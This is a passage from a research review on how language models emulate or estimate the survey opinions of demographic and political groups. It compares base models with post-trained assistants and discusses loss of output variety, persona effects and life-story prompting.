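The researchers then trained simple word models on separate collections of liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. The differences between these two word models correlated with the differences between the two personas at 0.64 on average. This suggests that a political label can make a language model connect ideas roughly as partisans do in their own writing, which counts against the view that the model only reproduces outsiders' descriptions. But the largest change was that each persona approved of its own side, which any outsider could have predicted. A stronger test would add a third word model, trained on what each side writes about the other, and check which one the personas match best.

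Kozlowski and colleagues trained probes to detect true statements when the model had no persona. When the model took on a liberal or conservative persona, these probes gave politically slanted results on controversial claims. A direction that researchers find in one context may therefore represent something different in another, including when the model is simulating a survey respondent.

Because OLMo 2's training text is public, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could compare the model with it directly. They counted how often the text linked women and men with each occupation and sport. These shares correlated at about 0.8 with the gender the model inferred when a user mentioned that occupation or sport. The model's associations follow its training text, but a sentence that says a nurse is a woman could come from the nurse, a patient or a government report. Nobody has yet counted opinions this way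 while separating group members' own statements from those of outsiders.

The internal evidence is most useful for testing whether the match between models and groups is a measurement artefact. The distances between groups in Robbani's study and the party activations in the election study do not depend on a preference for an option letter, yet both agree with real surveys to some extent. So the match cannot come entirely from the way researchers collect answers. Robbani's results are also difficult to explain as recall of specific polls, because a network that had stored Pew's breakdowns should be able to rank groups on individual questions, and Mistral-7B could not. Larger models may well have memorised more.

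Author inference requires two steps: the model has to represent who is writing, and its prediction of their opinions has to depend on that representation. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti provide good evidence for the first step, at least with artificial prompts. The evidence for the second comes mostly from steering, in which researchers change the model's activations themselves, and Zhang (2025) notes in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* that it remains unclear how a model's political representations contribute to its decisions. An experiment could test both steps by giving a model someone's posts about cooking or football, finding where its activations represent the writer's likely party, and removing that representation. If the model's predictions of that person's views on taxes then moved towards the national average, while its predictions about unrelated matters stayed the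 same, it would have been using its inference about the author.

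## How does training a model as an assistant change the match?

If models learn demographic correlations from internet text, base models should reproduce group opinions before any post-training. GPT-3, a base model, did so in the Brigham Young study. Post-training uses far less text, which developers choose mainly to teach helpfulness, so it should affect what a model has learned about groups less than how the model uses it. Researchers can check this by comparing each base model with the assistant its developer made from it.

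### Base models are better at playing a part

Grief-Albert and colleagues compared three pairs of models, one of Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters and two of Olmo 3, with 7 billion and 32 billion. Each model answered 59 economic questions from the 2019 Pew poll, each with four options, under seven conditions. The prompt did not describe the participant in one condition, and in the other six it described a Democrat, a Republican, a very liberal person, a very conservative person, someone with a high income or a Protestant.

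For emulation, the base models continued an interview, while the assistants followed an instruction to answer as such a participant. All of them wrote free text, and the researchers raised the assistants' temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety. For estimation, the models stated percentages. The table shows the total variation distance from the real answers, averaged over the seven conditions.

| Model | Emulation | Estimation |
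|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.263 | 0.236 |
| Qwen3 14B, assistant | 0.458 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.248 | 0.278 |
| Olmo 3 7B, assistant | 0.372 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.274 | 0.223 |
| Olmo 3 32B, assistant | 0.427 | 0.185 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not tested | 0.142 |
| Even spread over the options | 0.271 | 0.271 |

In all seven conditions, every base model emulated people better than the assistant trained from it. The base models were still not very accurate, beating an even spread of answers across the options in only 11 of the 21 combinations of model and condition. They beat it in 20 when scored by Wasserstein distance, which accounts for the order of the options, so their misplaced answers were usually close to the right option.

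The base models also reproduced the distances between groups better than the assistants did. The researchers measured how far apart each pair of groups was in the poll and in the models' answers. The rank correlation between the two sets of distances was 0.61 to 0.75 for base models and 0.35 to 0.59 for assistants. The base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70 per cent of their size in the poll, while the assistants roughly doubled them.

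The mixture formula may explain the 70 per cent. In the hypothetical town, 40 per cent of churchgoers and 80 per cent of everyone else favour Sunday opening. Suppose a speaker mentions going to church, but the model gives this only an 85 per cent probability of being true. It will predict 46 per cent support (0.85 × 40 + 0.15 × 80). If it is equally unsure about a speaker who claims not to go, it will predict 74 per cent. The predicted gap is therefore 28 points, which is 70 per cent of the real 40-point gap. Such uncertainty can't widen a gap, so the assistants' exaggeration must have another cause.

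The comparison is imperfect because the base models and the assistants received different prompts. When there was no description, the assistants were told to "reflect the full range of American opinion", which a single answer cannot do. The base models gave unusable replies 13 to 21 per cent of the time.

Conversations show a similar pattern. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) had seven matched pairs of base models and assistants continue conversations from five collections, including Reddit threads and chats with AI assistants. A model that has learned how people write should assign a real person's reply about the same probability as a reply it generates itself. The base models came close to this, but the assistants gave their own replies very high probabilities and real people's replies much lower ones.

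### Assistants are better at describing opinion

Assistants were generally better at estimation, although the small Olmo assistant was slightly worse than its base model. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate model, with an average error of 0.142. Its error was smallest for very liberal people (0.119) and largest for very conservative people (0.174).

Each model's ratio of emulation error to estimation error was between 0.9 and 1.2 for the base models and between 1.3 and 2.3 for the assistants, so most of the gap between describing a group's opinions and answering as its members appeared during post-training. The larger Olmo assistant could state a group's opinions fairly accurately but could not reproduce them when it answered as individual members. The probes that beat models' outputs in the previous section also suggest that models contain information their answers don't show.

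Meister and colleagues measured this gap in five assistants. When the models wrote out 30 answers instead of stating percentages, error rose by 9 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 44 per cent for Anthropic's Opus, which was the best of the five at stating percentages. The researchers also asked people to guess how various groups had answered. On questions about American opinion and taste in books, people's error was 0.250 and GPT-4's was 0.204. Meister and colleagues do not find GPT-4's lower error reassuring, since nobody would replace a survey with people's guesses about each other.

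Models also relied on stereotypes when answering as members of a group. Simulated Democrats said they were "very likely" to read a given book 25 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for real Democrats. Giving the models examples of the group's real answers to similar questions greatly reduced this error.

In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu and colleagues found that the percentages a model states were closer to national opinion on the World Values Survey than its option probabilities were, mainly because their spread was more realistic. The two methods were about equally accurate on the most popular answer, but they often disagreed about which answer that was, so stated percentages can describe behaviour the model never shows. Liu and colleagues suggest a weighted average of the two distributions. This raised agreement with the model's most likely reply from 71.6 to 95.6 per cent, but it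 also increased the total variation distance from human answers from 0.288 to 0.338.

A much larger comparison seems at first to contradict the finding that base models simulate people better. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, tested 45 models on 20 datasets of surveys, economic choices, moral dilemmas and other tasks, with participants from more than 130 countries. In simplified form, the score is

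S = 100 × (1 − TV(model, people) / TV(even spread, people))

A perfect match scores 100 and an even spread scores 0. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best with 40.8, while the best base model, a version of OLMo 2, scored 15.9. Among models with more than about 10 billion parameters, assistants usually scored higher than their base models.

*SimBench* used option probabilities for base models and stated percentages for assistants. Each method suits its type of model, but the comparison only shows that assistants are good at estimating a group's opinions. It doesn't show whether they are good at emulating the group. Across eight models, the *SimBench* score had a correlation of 0.94 with MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, but only 0.48 with a test of advanced mathematics. These correlations fit the estimation reading, because a model that has learned more about the world is likely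 to be better at estimating public opinion.

The benefit of post-training also depended on how much people disagreed. Across 13 matched pairs of base and post-trained models, post-training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions that nearly everyone answered the same way. The benefit shrank steadily as people's answers became more varied, and the base models did better on the most divisive questions. Hu and colleagues estimate that post-training added 6.5 points on average, probably by making models better at following instructions, and subtracted 1.7 by narrowing the models' answers. The net gain is a poor guide to how well models match divided groups, for which the loss matters most.

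Even the five best models did 1.3 to 4.6 points worse at predicting one group's answers than a whole population's. The gap was largest for groups defined by how religious they were (9.9 points) and smallest for men and women (1.2). The researchers deliberately chose questions on which groups differed, so the gap is probably smaller on typical questions.

### Where does the variety go?

Some post-training methods reward a model for good answers, which can favour a single answer even when people are divided. If a model were rewarded whenever it agreed with a randomly chosen churchgoer about Sunday opening, it would get more reward by always answering "no" than by matching the real 60/40 split. Pretraining, by contrast, penalises a model for leaving out the minority's view.

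Rewards are not the main cause of lost variety in at least one family of models. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through its stages of post-training. The model first imitates example answers, then learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally learns from rewards. They generated 16 answers to every prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows changes as percentages of the base model's variety.

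| Version | Imitation | Better and worse answers | Rewards | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Rewards only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think version learned from text by just two other AI models, while the Instruct version learned from a wider range of sources. Karouzos and colleagues concluded that the choice of training data largely determines when variety disappears. This fits the mixture formula, because a model that learns from two very similar authors should predict what those authors would write. Turning off the Think version's reasoning did not restore the variety.

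Losing variety can be useful for maths problems if it removes wrong answers, but survey questions about values have no wrong answers. On a set of prompts about contested values, the Think version lost 78 per cent of the base model's variety. The study did not test whether any version could simulate demographic groups, so we don't know whether group opinions are lost at the same training stages as variety.

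Post-training can also tilt a model towards one group's opinions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three base models on survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, usually answered differently. They varied the share of examples with each group's answer from 0 to 100 per cent. With all five combinations of training methods, the models favoured the more common side more strongly than the examples did. Having the models reason before answering reduced this effect. Developers could therefore accidentally give an assistant a clear political leaning through a modest imbalance in its training examples.

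A simulated population can also give varied answers without its members consistently differing from each other. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tested for this by asking each simulated person twice which colour they associated with a word. Real people's answers differ more from other people's answers than from their own earlier ones. If a model is only adding random noise to one shared set of associations, its simulated people will differ from each other about as much as they differ from their own earlier answers.

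The researchers measured the gap between them in small models with 7 billion parameters. People scored 15.8, and no model scored close to that. Training on human or AI preferences lowered the score by about another 0.5. Most of the models without this training had already learned to follow instructions, so the study mainly isolates the effect of the later preference training. Describing a different person in each prompt helped less than adding unrelated or scrambled text, which suggests that the descriptions did not produce distinct individuals.

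### One character or less randomness?

Marks and colleagues' persona selection model is one explanation for these changes. In this account, a base model learns to simulate many characters, including real people and fictional ones, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Grief-Albert and colleagues apply this idea to surveys, suggesting that when an assistant answers as a Republican, the model may be simulating a helpful Assistant who is playing a Republican. The Assistant would be good at estimation, because a helpful character answers factual questions as accurately as it can, but its impressions of other people would all be rather alike.

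Some evidence for the persona selection model comes from the network's activations, where Lu and colleagues found a direction that separates the Assistant from other characters. The direction also exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. According to Kang and colleagues, it persists even when a prompt assigns the model another persona. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of assistants' behaviour their persona selection model explains.

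A simpler explanation is that post-training makes a model less random, which could exaggerate differences between groups even without stereotypes. Suppose it squares the probability of each answer and rescales the results to add up to one. Churchgoers' support for Sunday opening falls from 40 to 31 per cent, everyone else's rises from 80 to 94, and the gap grows from 40 points to 63. If the model becomes so predictable that it always gives a group's most popular answer, the gap is 100 points. But two groups with 60 and 80 per cent support would both end up at 100, so the gap between them would disappear.

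Researchers could compare assistants with their base models on questions where two groups share the same most popular answer. A severe loss of randomness should make the groups look almost identical on these questions. If the assistant still exaggerates their differences, something else must be involved, such as the Assistant's idea of each group. A more direct test would be to steer the model's activations away from the Assistant persona while it answers as members of a group. If the persona account is right, the answers within the group should become varied again. The Olmo 3 checkpoints are public, so researchers could also repeat the survey test after each stage of post-training.

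The evidence partly supports both explanations. In tests by Meister and colleagues, making GPT-4's option probabilities less extreme cut its error from 0.550 to 0.273, so overconfidence caused much of that error. The same kind of adjustment hardly helped Llama 3 70B, and raising the temperature does not restore the lost variety when models write free text.

Loss of randomness also doesn't explain why the match worsens more on some subjects than others. On a questionnaire about manipulative attitudes, which developers train assistants not to have, the five best models in *SimBench* all did worse than a guess that spread responses evenly across the options. Loss of randomness doesn't easily explain, either, why the labels tested by Occhipinti and colleagues made assistants exaggerate a tiny difference between women and other people.

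### Life stories instead of instructions

Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, argues that many reported failures of simulation come from telling an assistant to play a role, and that researchers should instead give base models a life story to continue. Because a short list of traits fits many people with different opinions, it leaves the model much less certain about who is speaking than a long first-person account does.

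In a method called Anthology, a base model writes these stories in reply to prompts such as "Tell me about yourself." Researchers then estimate the probability that each narrator has a certain age, sex, education and so on, and match the stories to real survey participants. The score for a match is

match = P(same age group) × P(same sex) × P(same education) × …

For example, if a narrator has a 90 per cent chance of being a woman and a 50 per cent chance of having a degree, the score for a female graduate is 0.45. The base model then answers the survey with the matched story placed before each question. Kang reports that, on three Pew surveys, these answers were closer to the real distributions and more consistent with each other than answers from other ways of describing a person.

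*Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) extended the life stories into simulated interviews averaging about 2,500 tokens. An assistant model rejected replies that contradicted earlier ones or drifted into unrelated material such as computer code or music credits. The researchers tested the models on questions that members of a group and outsiders answer differently, such as whether Democrats or Republicans would undermine democracy to help their own party. People tend to overestimate how willing the opposing party is to do this. The life stories brought the models' answers up to 87 per cent closer to people's than earlier methods did, and both their length and their consistency mattered.

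The 87 per cent figure is a best case. Recall could also account for some of the success, because the partisan misperceptions had already appeared in published studies. Still, base models wrote the life stories, so the stories can't have added outside information about either party and must have helped the models make better use of what they had learned in pretraining. A life story also resembles what group members write about themselves, whereas a label such as "Republican" often comes from someone else.

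Giving a model a life story may not work with assistants. Liu, Shang and colleagues found that it made no difference on average when mostly small assistants simulated classic experiments. Kang argues that assistants don't reliably treat the story as defining who they are, because training makes them fall back on politeness and ideas about how such a person ought to behave. The two studies used different tasks, so they don't isolate the effect of post-training.

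Base models have their own weaknesses, such as wandering off the subject and losing track of a person's aims in a long conversation. Kang and colleagues therefore had a base model write several possible replies and an assistant model choose one without changing the wording. This combination gave the best overall accuracy and variety in their tests.

Nobody outside the leading companies can check whether base models keep their advantage among the most capable models, because the companies don't release the base versions of those models. The base models that Grief-Albert and colleagues tested had at most 32 billion parameters. The companies could run the comparison themselves. Anthropic, for example, has access to the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, since Marks and colleagues, writing for the company, include a passage generated by that model.
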